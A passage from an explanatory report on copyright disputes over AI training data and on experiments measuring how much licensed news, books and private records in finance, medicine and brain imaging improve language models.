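Novelists worry about a flood of AI-written books. In the 2025 case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that AI could produce so much writing that it crowds out human work, even if no AI-written book copies a protected passage. Lawyers call this market dilution, and Kang reports that at least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss it. The publishers warned Stein that their members could lose sales to AI books "built on the backs of their own works". Unions for actors and screenwriters quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would worry more about "us substituting for them on Amazon" as the models improved.

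Authors Alliance calls this "ordinary competition". The EFF gives the example of readers who choose AI-assisted romance novels over *Bridgerton*, and says its author, Julia Quinn, has no right to keep those books off the market. Authors Alliance adds that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If Quinn could sue over sales lost to AI-assisted romances, a court might later have to consider a similar claim against a human novelist who learned the genre from her books. In a commentary on the government's filing, Sag points out that Chhabria made the suggestion without hearing argument on it, and ruled for Meta anyway.

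Sag also argues that the rights of individual authors are poorly suited to addressing a collective harm. If a developer removed Quinn's novels from the corpus, its model would probably write romances almost as well, so she could not trace her lost sales to the use of her own books. Publishers can answer that this reasoning would excuse any amount of copying, as long as each author's share is small.

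The plaintiffs also lost some of their evidence in October, when Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had said the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. Albanese notes that the author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. Sales figures alone would not have shown how much harm unlicensed training did, because a model trained only on openly licensed text could also write romances that some readers would buy. The harm is the sales lost to the actual model minus those that would have been lost to the other model, and nobody has published that comparison for books.

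If paywalled text adds little to a model, publishers have a weaker claim to harm and to a large fee. But if developers can't do without it, as OpenAI told Parliament about copyrighted material in general, they have a harder time arguing that it is worth nothing.

### Wikimedia's line between training and answering

In a brief of October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, agreed with OpenAI about training and with the publishers about retrieval. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. Wikimedia wants chatbots that reproduce the articles to follow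 those rules.

Training doesn't show an article to readers, while an answer built by retrieval may show the author's sentences to someone who would otherwise have visited the page. Wikimedia told Stein that this disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences". A newspaper could make the same complaint about the Dudamel article, although it would want a fee more than a credit.

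Wikimedia disagrees more with the publishers about collection. According to Rijo, the foundation does not regard scraping by itself as a "use" under copyright law, whereas the publishers want to hold OpenAI liable from the moment it acquired their articles. A ruling that followed Wikimedia's view would therefore help publishers with news that people ask about today, but give them little for an archive that developers use only for training. Bonk (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*, reports the foundation's fear that an extreme decision in either direction could threaten the open web. Wikimedia's own position explains much of this compromise, since it gives its text away and builds machine-learning tools but still needs people to visit Wikipedia.

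### Does a paywall change the ethics of copying?

Copyright covers free blog posts too, so anyone who thinks training on a Times article requires consent should think the same about a blog post. A paywall adds the publisher's condition that people pay to read the text. A developer who downloads a book from a shadow library knowingly ignores that condition.

The Authors Guild and other plaintiffs have asked Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books and "trading the books between them as currency". The Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated sources to count heavily against fair use. Sag would consider it only when assessing the effect on the market, but accepts that lawful access may matter in some circumstances.

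If the wrong lies in getting past the paywall, a developer could fix it by buying one subscription, or one copy of each book. Anthropic did something close to this when it bought and scanned millions of printed books. But one more subscription would earn publishers almost nothing, and they want much more than that. In the brief to Stein that Albanese quotes, publishers' groups object to "uncompensated appropriation" of creative work where licensing is practical. They are objecting to training without a licence, so their objection applies equally to text that anyone can read for free.

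The paywall also matters less once text has spread. Fan and colleagues found that many passages from the Times also appear on other sites. A crawler that collects a reposted article from an open page has not bypassed a paywall, and the developer may not know where the article came from. Someone who thinks the publisher's wishes matter could still expect the developer to filter out the copies it can recognise.

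### Opening the scientific literature

The argument that paywalls fund the work is harder to apply to academic journals, which rarely pay the researchers who write the papers or the reviewers who check them. Universities and public funders usually pay for the research, and subscriptions cover editing, hosting and the publisher's profit.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, want the scientific literature to be open to both people and AI agents. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they gave groups of AI agents a topic and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, more than the researchers could quickly review. They ask what counts as new when the agents cannot read part of the literature. An agent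 might spend days on a result already published in a journal it can't open, and a human reviewer would then have to spot the duplicate.

Open access would remove the need to pay publishers for reading, but journals would still cost money to run. Many open journals charge authors or their funders instead. Newspapers do not have research grants to fund their reporting, so the proposal does not carry over to news.

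### Who would receive the money?

A licence fee goes to the copyright owner, who is often not the writer. A newspaper usually owns what its staff reporters write, and nothing obliges it to spend the fee on more reporting. Book authors tend to have more say. HarperCollins needed its authors' permission for the Microsoft deal, and authors made the price public.

How much each rights holder receives also depends heavily on how many share the money. Suppose a developer paid $1 billion for a corpus of a trillion tokens, at the same rate for every token. An article of a thousand tokens would earn $1, and a 100,000-word book about $133. The 10.8 million articles in the news publishers' case would earn about $10.8 million in total. HarperCollins could get $5,000 a title because Microsoft was buying a limited selection of books.

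A single author also has little bargaining power, because leaving out one book makes little difference to a developer. Barcott has signed up with Created by Humans, a startup that offers authors' books to developers individually or in batches. A blogger with a few hundred free posts would probably not earn enough from licensing to interest an agent, even though developers may have trained on all of them.

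## Experiments on adding copyrighted text to general language models

An archive's value to a developer depends partly on how much it improves a model. Several research groups have tried to measure this effect by training similar models with and without copyrighted text. Their results range from a small drop in performance to a gain of about 7%, and much of that range comes from how they set up the experiments.

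### Norway's Mímir project

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers trained models on their material. The Ministry of Culture and Equality wanted evidence before it designed a scheme, so it turned to the National Library. The library receives copies of what Norwegian publishers produce, and it has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. It made separate agreements with broadcasters and newspaper groups for material it lacked, such as paywalled articles.

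The library and two universities then trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, in a project called Mímir. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the two corpora the team began with. The "base" corpus had 40.1 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia, code, government reports, and books and newspapers that the library could already use. The "extended" corpus added 18.1 billion words of books and 9.1 billion words of newspapers that publishers control.

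The team trained one model on each corpus from scratch, for 64,000 steps of about 4 million tokens, or roughly 270 billion tokens per model. It trained another pair the same way but started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a mostly English model from the French company Mistral AI. It made nine more by training the from-scratch base model for another 10,000 steps, each on one kind of publisher text, such as newspapers or fiction. It made the last four by fine-tuning the first four to follow instructions.

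All the models took 28 Norwegian tests, which the team grouped into nine skills. Each skill has a score out of 100, and the total is the sum of the nine. These are the totals for the base model and some of the models that trained on publisher text, all from scratch:

| Training text | Publisher text (billion words) | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | none | 413.98 | |
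| Extended corpus | 27.2 | 441.83 | +6.73% |
| Base, then nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | 440.97 | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | 9.0 | 440.35 | +6.37% |
| Base, then books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.64 | +5.23% |
| Base, then books | 18.1 | 427.30 | +3.22% |
| Base, then translated books | 4.7 | 409.54 | −1.07% |
| Base, then fiction | 5.3 | 408.20 | −1.40% |

Adding newspapers helped about twice as much as adding books, with half as many words. Most of the gain from newspapers came from the skill the team calls Norwegian language, which covers grammar, commas and idioms. That score rose from 38.3 to 58.2, while world knowledge barely moved, from 41.1 to 41.6. The newspapers seem to have taught the model to write better Norwegian but hardly any new facts.

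Part of the gain from newspapers also looks like luck. The model's translation score jumped from 41.6 to 52.9, but three other models trained on newspapers mixed with books scored between 40.0 and 40.6. Without that jump, the gain would be 3.6%.

De la Rosa and colleagues call fiction the only addition that hurt performance, although their own scores also put the model trained on translated books below the base. Fiction lowered scores for reading comprehension and summarisation but made the model's writing more varied. None of the tests asked for a story, and they say the field needs new benchmarks for creative writing and plot understanding. A novelist could fairly object that the project judged fiction by tasks few people read it for.

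### Corpus size and the missing control

When the team added Norwegian books and newspapers to the extended model's training data, it also added about 15 billion words of other text to keep the balance between languages. This doubled the amount of code and nearly tripled the amount of Wikipedia text. About a third of the new words therefore did not come from the publishers, and the 6.73% gain includes any effect those words had. They probably contributed to the gain in world knowledge, which was 2.3 points for the extended model but no more than 0.8 for any of the nine models with only publisher text added.

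The extended corpus was also twice as large. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the base model went through its corpus about three times and the extended model about twice. A model usually learns more from new text than from repeats, so some of the gain may come from having more text of any kind. The team could have tested this with a third corpus, as large as the extended one but filled with ordinary Norwegian web pages.

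The nine specialised models have a different problem because they trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model they were compared with, or about 16% longer. None of the 17 models is a base model that spent those extra steps on more base text, so it is unclear how much of the newspaper gain came from the newspapers and how much from longer training. Without that control, the results probably overstate the benefit of the publishers' text. Longer training did not guarantee a better score, though, since the fiction and translation models also trained longer and still scored below the base model.

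Comparing the nine models with one another is fairer, because they all had the same number of extra training steps. But a small collection repeats more often in 10,000 steps than a large one. By a rough count, the fiction model went through its novels four times, while the model trained on all the books and newspapers went through its text once. Performance fell only with the two smallest collections, fiction and translated books. Repetition may have caused some of the drop, although the newspaper collection was also fairly small and its model did well.

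The scores are noisy. The team trained each model once and kept the best result from several prompts for each test, which favors lucky answers. It also used different chips for different models. A check with a smaller model showed that the final loss varied by less than 0.05 between the sites. By the formula discussed earlier, doubling a trillion-token corpus lowers the loss by about 0.03, which is less than that limit.

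### Starting from Mistral's weights

The gain from publisher text almost vanished in the models that started from Mistral 7B. The base version scored 480.28 and the extended version 482.98, a difference of 0.6%. The authors say they would need further tests to know whether it is statistically significant. Starting from Mistral's weights added 66 points to the base model, more than twice the 28 points that the extended corpus added when training from scratch. The original Mistral 7B, with no extra Norwegian training, scored 448.01, higher than the from-scratch model trained with all the publishers' text.

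One explanation is that Mistral 7B had already trained on so much text that adding more brought diminishing returns. Another is that its corpus already contained similar books and newspapers, perhaps some of the same ones. Mistral AI has not published the corpus, so de la Rosa and colleagues could not check. They call this a notable flaw in their design and wish they had used a model with public training data, such as OLMo.

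The explanations have different implications for publishers. If Mistral 7B had simply trained on plenty of text, publishers' archives add little to a model already trained on a wide range of text. If it had trained on text like theirs, the experiment compared a model that had some of this text with one that had more, and the 0.6% understates what the text is worth.

Instruction tuning also narrowed the gap. Research assistants wrote nearly 5,000 instructions with good answers, and training on these raised the from-scratch base model by 31 points, slightly more than the extended corpus had. The extended model's lead fell from 28 points to 13. For the models that started from Mistral, the lead fell to half a point.

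These results suggest that a Norwegian company that can build on an existing model would gain little from the archives, at least on these tests. The archives are more useful to a developer who must account for every text in the corpus, because that developer cannot start from a model whose training data is unknown.

### The rights-holders' reply

The team planned to release the base corpus and models, but never the models trained on publishers' text. It believed its agreements allowed this release, including one that covered the use of newspapers in language technology. After the partners saw results showing that newspapers improve a model, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements, because the old permission now looked too generous.

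De la Rosa and colleagues removed the newspapers that rights-holders had withdrawn, about a billion words, and trained new models on the rest. At that scale, the new models performed on par with the originals, so the team released them in place of the base models. The rights-holders' demand still makes sense if they expected every other developer to rely on the same permission.

### Leaving out websites that block AI crawlers

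In the ablation described earlier, Fan and colleagues in Switzerland removed text instead of adding it. They compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with and without pages from sites that block AI crawlers. Removing those sites reduced the corpus by 8% of its tokens.

On ten standard tests, the model with the opted-out pages averaged 42.5, and the model without them averaged 42.8. For a third model, the researchers also removed 1,158 news sites, another 4% of the tokens, and reported an average of 42.6, but the ten scores in their table average 42.75, the same as for the second model. The researchers conclude that a model's general knowledge would hardly suffer if all news publishers blocked crawlers.

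The averages are a poor measure of what a model learns from newspapers, because models this small do badly on several of the tests. Winogrande asks which of two things a sentence refers to, so guessing scores 50%. The model with opted-out pages scored 52.2 and the one without them 57.5. Leaving out Winogrande reverses the order of the averages, and the model with opted-out pages leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Scores on two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, were also within a few points of guessing.

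On a test of factual knowledge, however, the models trained without opted-out pages were worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead. The researchers suggest that this is because tables are common in the removed scientific and medical pages, and because newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They found no loss on questions about politics or recent changes in the world, where they had expected newspapers to matter most.

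Republication probably explains much of this. Most of the wording from the Times survived in copies on other sites, and other outlets report the same facts. One surviving passage came from an opinion piece that the British site UNILAD had quoted at length, and another came from a technology story on an Italian blog.

Some sites that block AI crawlers also republish text from other sources. Many pages on Medical Xpress, for example, consist of press releases and news agency stories that also appear elsewhere, so removing those pages from the corpus removes one of several copies.

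The experiment measures what a model loses when a developer stops collecting text from publishers' own sites, but copies of their articles may remain elsewhere in the corpus. To measure the effect of removing the articles themselves, the researchers could also have searched the corpus for matching passages and deleted them.

To test directly for knowledge of the Times, they had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Times articles. The model trained with opted-out pages got 28.9% right, the one trained without them got 27.5%, and guessing would get 25%. GPT-4o got 89.8% without being shown the articles. Perhaps it had trained on them, learned the same facts elsewhere, or worked out the answers from the options. The 1.4-point difference between two models that scored close to chance is weak evidence about how much a model of GPT-4o's size would lose without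 the opted-out pages.

### The medical exception

Medical text was the one clear exception to these results. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out pages and trained it on 100 billion more, in some runs adding back the opted-out pages from one field. With the medical pages, the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. News and mathematics pages changed the PubMedQA score by no more than 0.2.

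The 1.6-point gain on PubMedQA is modest. The test has 1,000 expert-answered questions, so the gain is at most 16 questions. It is more convincing because two medical tests improved together, but the same pages made no difference to PubMedQA in a shorter run, in which the model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total.

The opted-out medical sites also supplied more text, about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites. The extra training used each field in proportion to its share of the original corpus, so the model saw far more restored medical text than restored news. News might have shown an effect too if the researchers had restored as much of it.

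Most of the nine medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, are free to read, so this result is not mainly about paywalls. BioMed Central publishes open-access journals, and a developer who respects its block on crawlers can get many of the same papers from PubMed Central, a public archive. JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's journal site, is the main one of the nine that charges for much of its content.

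### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues went further than the Swiss researchers by leaving out all text they had no licence to use. To compare their Common Pile with other corpora, they trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb, an ordinary web corpus, scored highest on most of the tests. The Common Pile model scored highest on school science and on MMLU, which covers academic subjects, probably because the collection includes many research papers. The Common Pile model also outscored models trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test.

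The model was weak at everyday common sense, such as how to do a household job or what is likely to happen next in a scene. The researchers point to the scarcity of personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport in their collection. People put most of that writing on the web for free. The Common Pile therefore mainly lacks text that is copyrighted but free to read, which a licence for a newspaper archive would not supply.

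The researchers then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat Llama 1 7B and other models with the same training budget on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on code. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 7B.

Meta released both Llama models in 2023, and the Comma team had two more years of published methods to draw on. For example, it finished training with a selection of its best sources and averaged ten saved copies of the model. Better methods may have made up for weaker data, so a tie with Llama does not prove that unlicensed text adds nothing. The comparison between small models is cleaner because only the corpus differed.

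Comma also remains well behind newer models. Qwen3 8B, a similarly sized model that Alibaba released in 2025, did better on most of the tests after training on 36 trillion tokens. The leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of both. Kandpal and colleagues could not simply train for longer because they were running out of text. For the 2-trillion-token model, they trained on the same mixture twice, which repeated some sources up to 16 times.

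### What books add

After Books3 was removed in 2023, later teams trained on the same public mixtures without its pirated books, which created an accidental experiment. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared results from before and after the removal for methods that help a model handle long documents.

Han and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On public-domain novels, with 32,000 tokens of text, a method called YaRN had a perplexity of 6.32 with Books3 and 7.14 without it, which is about 13% higher. Another method, CEPE, had a perplexity of 6.66 with Books3 and 6.80 without it, about 2% higher. Han and colleagues think Books3 helped because professional authors write well-structured prose with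 little noise.

The CEPE comparison does not isolate the effect of removing Books3. The researchers got the figures without Books3 by running the released code themselves, so some of the difference may come from the rerun. One would also expect the loss of 196,000 books to hurt most on books, but with 4,000 tokens of text, CEPE's perplexity rose by 1.4% on novels and by 7.2% on mathematical writing.

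A better method can also make up for some missing data. The researchers' own system, which never trained on Books3, scored 6.00 on novels of 128,000 tokens, while CEPE trained with Books3 scored 5.99. They tested on only ten documents of that length.

Meta's researchers have also measured the effect of books, and their results became public in 2025 through a lawsuit by authors. They replaced some of Llama's training data with pirated books from Library Genesis, according to dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training*. The following figures come from an internal Meta document, as reported in a Business Insider article reposted by the blog newscontroller (2025). Adding science, technology and fiction books improved the score on BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions about short passages, by 4.5%, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. Scores on SIQA, which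 has questions about social situations, improved by up to 5.5%.

Replacing text is a better design than adding it because the total amount of training stays the same. But there were only two tests, and a gain in answering yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of a better model overall. The "4.5%" gain is also ambiguous. It would raise a score of 70 to 74.5 if it means percentage points, or to about 73.2 if it means a share of the old score.

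The fiction result contradicts the one from Norway, where the fiction model's reading comprehension score fell from 38.0 to 33.7. Meta used a much larger corpus, in English, and the Norwegian model may have been harmed by repeated training on the same novels. Neither experiment can settle whether novels help models in general.

Meta's conduct is evidence that it valued books. It tried to license them from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than expected, according to the US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The authors suing Meta alleged that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved the use of a pirated dataset, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). The judge, who ruled for Meta, accepted that books make "especially valuable training data", in a passage the Authors Guild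 quotes. But pirated books cost Meta almost nothing up front, so its choice to use them shows only that it expected some benefit.

### A German model that bought a press archive

Soofi S is a German and English model that a publicly funded consortium trained in Munich between March and May 2026. Its developers wanted it to be as open as possible and built almost all of its corpus from public datasets. The one exception was text licensed from Genios, a German press database. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the archive as 193 million articles, or 57.6 billion words, from 916 newspapers and trade publications between 2010 and 2025.

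The archive made up 1.3% of the text prepared for the first and longest phase of training, and roughly 18% of the German text in that phase. Its share came to about 300 billion tokens, or five for every word in the archive, so the archive must have been repeated.

The Soofi S consortium had a good reason to pay for the archive, because high-quality German text is much scarcer than English and it was already repeating its best German web pages more than eight times. It filled much of the remaining gap with machine translations of English pages and with synthetic text. The licence does not let the consortium share the articles. This archive alone makes Soofi S fail the strictest definition of open source, which requires every training text to be available.

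Soofi S beat Apertus 70B, the best of the other fully open models in German, by 5.9 points on a set of German tests. The Genios press archive may have contributed, but the consortium also chose a different design and trained on a much larger share of German than usual. Comparing Soofi S with Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture, measures only the effect of the whole German and English mixture. To isolate the archive's effect, the consortium would have to train the model again with more translations or web pages in its place.

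Droste and colleagues reserved the second phase for their best data and doubled the German share to 15.3%. They list selected web pages, documents, Wikipedia, translations and synthetic reasoning as the German text in that phase, but not Genios. So they may have valued the Genios archive more as a large supply of natural German than as their best text.

### Language, scale and the frontier

These results depend heavily on language. In English, removing opted-out sites had an average effect close to zero, since the web holds so much other English text. The 6% to 7% gains appeared in Norwegian, for models with a small corpus. German is in between, with enough web text to train a strong model but too little good text to avoid repeating it during training. If translated and synthetic text keeps improving, the advantage of a national archive should shrink for grammar and style, but translated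 English pages will not cover a planning dispute that only a local paper reported.

It is less clear what happens as models grow. The Norwegian results suggest that publisher text adds less once a model has trained on a lot of other text. The Swiss medical result suggests the opposite, since the restored pages improved PubMedQA scores only after 1.7 trillion tokens. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorise more readily, so a large model might retain rare facts from an archive that a small one could not. The Norwegian and Swiss results could both be right if general skills level off while specialist knowledge keeps growing, but each comes from a single set of runs.

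All of the controlled experiments were much smaller in scale than today's leading models. The Mímir models were each trained on about 270 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth as many as Soofi S. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples halved the gap between the Mímir team's from-scratch models, and commercial models go through far more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The gap on general tests might therefore be even smaller in a finished commercial product, but no commercial developer has published that comparison.

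Cost is one reason there is no second version of Soofi S trained without the press archive. Training one would have roughly doubled the bill. Soofi S took about 253,000 chip-hours, nearly as many as the 270,000 for all 17 Mímir models together, and its chips were newer and faster.

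## Private and licensed data in finance, medicine, code and images

In the experiments on general models, the web already contained plenty of writing similar to the publishers' text. Some fields have no such substitute for private data. Nobody has posted a million brain scans online with a radiologist's report on each, so a hospital that trains on its own scans may get a better model than anyone could train on web data. Bloomberg trained a model on its own financial data in 2023, but the model's lead over the best general models disappeared within months.

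### BloombergGPT and what followed

Bloomberg sells financial data and news through its Terminal, a subscription service for traders and analysts. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that the company trained from scratch. The training corpus held 709 billion tokens, about half of them financial and half general.

Much of the financial half was not exclusive to Bloomberg. Of its 363 billion tokens, 298 billion came from Bloomberg's crawl of financial websites and 14 billion from company filings, which anyone can read. Articles and analysis by Bloomberg's own staff made up 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the whole corpus. The general half included the Pile, which contributed about 21 billion tokens of pirated books from Books3, four times as much text as Bloomberg's staff wrote.

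Wu and colleagues compared the model with three open general models of the time, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. On five public finance tests BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the best of the others 54.4. The gap was much wider on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, most of which ask whether a story is good or bad news for a particular company. There BloombergGPT again averaged 62.5, and the best rival scored 35.8. (News that a company will cut 10,000 jobs sounds bad but may please its investors, so the task takes some financial sense.)

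These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the financial text. The models differed in size, and BloombergGPT trained on 569 billion tokens while the others trained on between 300 and 472 billion. A fair test would compare BloombergGPT with an otherwise identical model trained only on general text. The gap in prediction loss was widest on company filings, and Wu and colleagues think this is because filings usually come as PDFs, which other developers left out of their training data. So part of the advantage probably came from cleaning up public documents.

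OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its paper. That summer Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran GPT-4 on the same public tests:

| Test | Best of the three older models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 50.3 | 51.1 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 |
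| Classifying headlines about gold | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, with the widest margins on news sentiment and on earnings reports, which require arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the BloombergGPT scores come from Bloomberg's paper and the test samples were not always the same. OpenAI has also not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which may have included plenty of financial text. On headlines and names, small models that other researchers trained on labelled examples of the task scored higher than both models, with 95.4 and 82.7 respectively.

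Outsiders could not run the internal tests on which BloombergGPT's lead had been largest, so GPT-4 might have lost on those. But Wayne Barlow, who runs the Terminal's products, told A-Team Insight in April 2026 (*Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*) that BloombergGPT is "not used at all in any of our products". The company's AI assistant, ASKB, runs on commercial models, open-weight models and some small ones that Bloomberg builds itself. It draws its answers from Bloomberg's data, research and news, according to The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*. Bloomberg still relies on its archive, but mainly as a source that other companies' models search.

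*Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025) describes other developers of finance models also moving from training from scratch to continued pretraining of open general models such as Llama and Qwen. Continued pretraining can take surprisingly little text. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained two small Llama models on 400 million tokens of US company filings and found that most of the improvement in predicting filings came in the first 200 million. The models' ability to predict general text hardly changed. Ponnock measured only how well the models predict text, and better prediction of filings does not guarantee better financial analysis.

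A specialist model still depends heavily on the general model it is built on. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. A finance model called Dianjin-R1-7B beat the general model it was built from, but its overall score was only 15.8%. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored between 38% and 52% on the two kinds of error for which the paper highlights its results.

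*FrontierFinance* (2026) is closer to an investment analyst's job. It has 220 research questions written by experts and a common setup that limits every system to public data. The in-house system of Samaya, an AI company that serves investors, scored 56%, compared with 49.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 46.4% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Samaya's lead can't come from private documents looked up during the test, but it could come from private training examples, better tools or both.

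### Payment records

Payment companies hold data that has no public version. In *TREASURE*, Yeh and Saini (2025) trained a model on Visa's card transactions and report that it improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over production systems. *CADENCE* (2026) gives the number of transactions as six billion. A second Visa model, described in *TransactionGPT* (2025), also beat a production system. The production systems presumably learned from Visa's records too, so these gains probably come more from using the data better than from having it.

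In a cleaner comparison, Ant International, a payments company, pretrained a model mainly on internal payment records and then adapted it to a different line of business. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) reports that the pretrained model did 34.5% better on the target business measure than the same design trained from scratch. On different merchants, it beat the scratch version with only a quarter of the labelled examples. In a four-month live trial, it cut the rate of losses by 37.88% compared with an earlier system. These results are good evidence that a long payment history helps, and a rival without a payment network could not have built either version.

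Scaling up this approach doesn't always help. *CADENCE* describes a similar model, PRAGMA, whose developers tested whether it could predict if a subscription payment would recur the next month. The improvement was modest and hardly changed when they made the model a hundred times larger.

### Hospital records

Hospital notes are private, and unlike medical textbooks, they record what later happened to each patient. Early results favoured models trained on them. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 language models on three tasks using hospital notes and found that small models pretrained on such notes matched or beat much larger general ones.

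*ClinicRealm* (2024, later revised to cover newer models) found that the general models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with no task-specific training, predicted deaths and readmissions from clinical notes better than GatorTron, an older model trained on clinical notes and fine-tuned for the task. Specialised models with plenty of labelled data still did best on structured records, such as tables of test results.

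GatorTron lost to much newer designs, so that comparison can't separate the effect of private data from the effect of model age. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They then fine-tuned Lang1 and general models on five hospital tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days or whether an insurer will refuse a claim.

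The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 50%. The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. It also worked at another health system, which suggests that it learned more than the practices of a single hospital.

Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did badly on four of the five tasks, all except predicting deaths. That partly conflicts with *ClinicRealm*, in which general models also did well on readmissions. One possible reason is that *ClinicRealm* uses MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset that outside researchers can apply to access, while Jiang and colleagues tested on New York notes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs supervised fine-tuning in any case, and that pretraining on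 records makes the fine-tuning more efficient.

Comet, a model from the medical-records software company Epic, learned from more records than Lang1 did. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained it on the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos, a database that pools de-identified records from Epic's customers. The training data includes no general text. Comet reads a patient's history as a sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and predicts the next event as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, it generates many possible futures and calculates the share that include a stroke.

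Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat models built for each task, although it did worse at predicting outcomes for patients with high cholesterol. Those models were also trained on Cosmos data, so the result shows that one general model of patient histories can replace many specialised ones, but not how much better Cosmos is than public data. Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with model size and the amount of training, which favours whoever has the most records. Only health systems that contribute data to Cosmos can use it and the tools built on it.

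Good rankings may not be enough to guide treatment. Stanford HAI's *Why Zero-Shot Clinical Predictions Are Risky* says models that simulate patients' futures are roughly where language models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It warns that a doctor who takes a simulated future as a prediction may overtreat patients at low risk and miss those at high risk.

### A million brain scans

Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, compared a model trained on private data with a recent general one. Their model, Neuro-VL, learned from nearly a million MRI and CT studies, each with a radiologist's report, that Michigan Medicine collected from 450,000 patients between 1995 and 2025. The researchers first trained an image-reading component to match the scans to the reports. They then connected it to Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and trained the two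 on questions and answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

Across roughly 32,000 questions about where an abnormality is, what it looks like and what disease it shows, Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points on average and led in 16 of 17 question groups. Many of the scans came from public datasets covering 21 countries, so Neuro-VL had learned more than how Michigan's radiologists write. Its lead was especially large on children's scans, where it answered 89.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4.

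Private scans alone were not enough. The team's earlier model, NeuroVFM, also trained on hospital scans, but it scored 23.0 points below Neuro-VL, which puts it about 7 points behind GPT-5.4. The design of the model and the way it learned to answer questions therefore mattered a great deal too.

Neuro-VL was also less affected by misleading prompts than GPT-5.4, partly because its fine-tuning included examples of correcting a user's false assumption. When a prompt suggested the wrong diagnosis, Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 95.1% to 90.2%, while GPT-5.4's fell from 99.6% to 44.5%.

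It is hard to guess how long the lead will last. GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model when the paper came out in November 2026. A general model would probably need a similar collection of scans to catch up fully, but other hospital systems have such collections and could sell access to them. Zhao and colleagues have also published Neuro-VL's weights, so anyone can now benefit from that training without having the scans.

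### Unpublished protein structures

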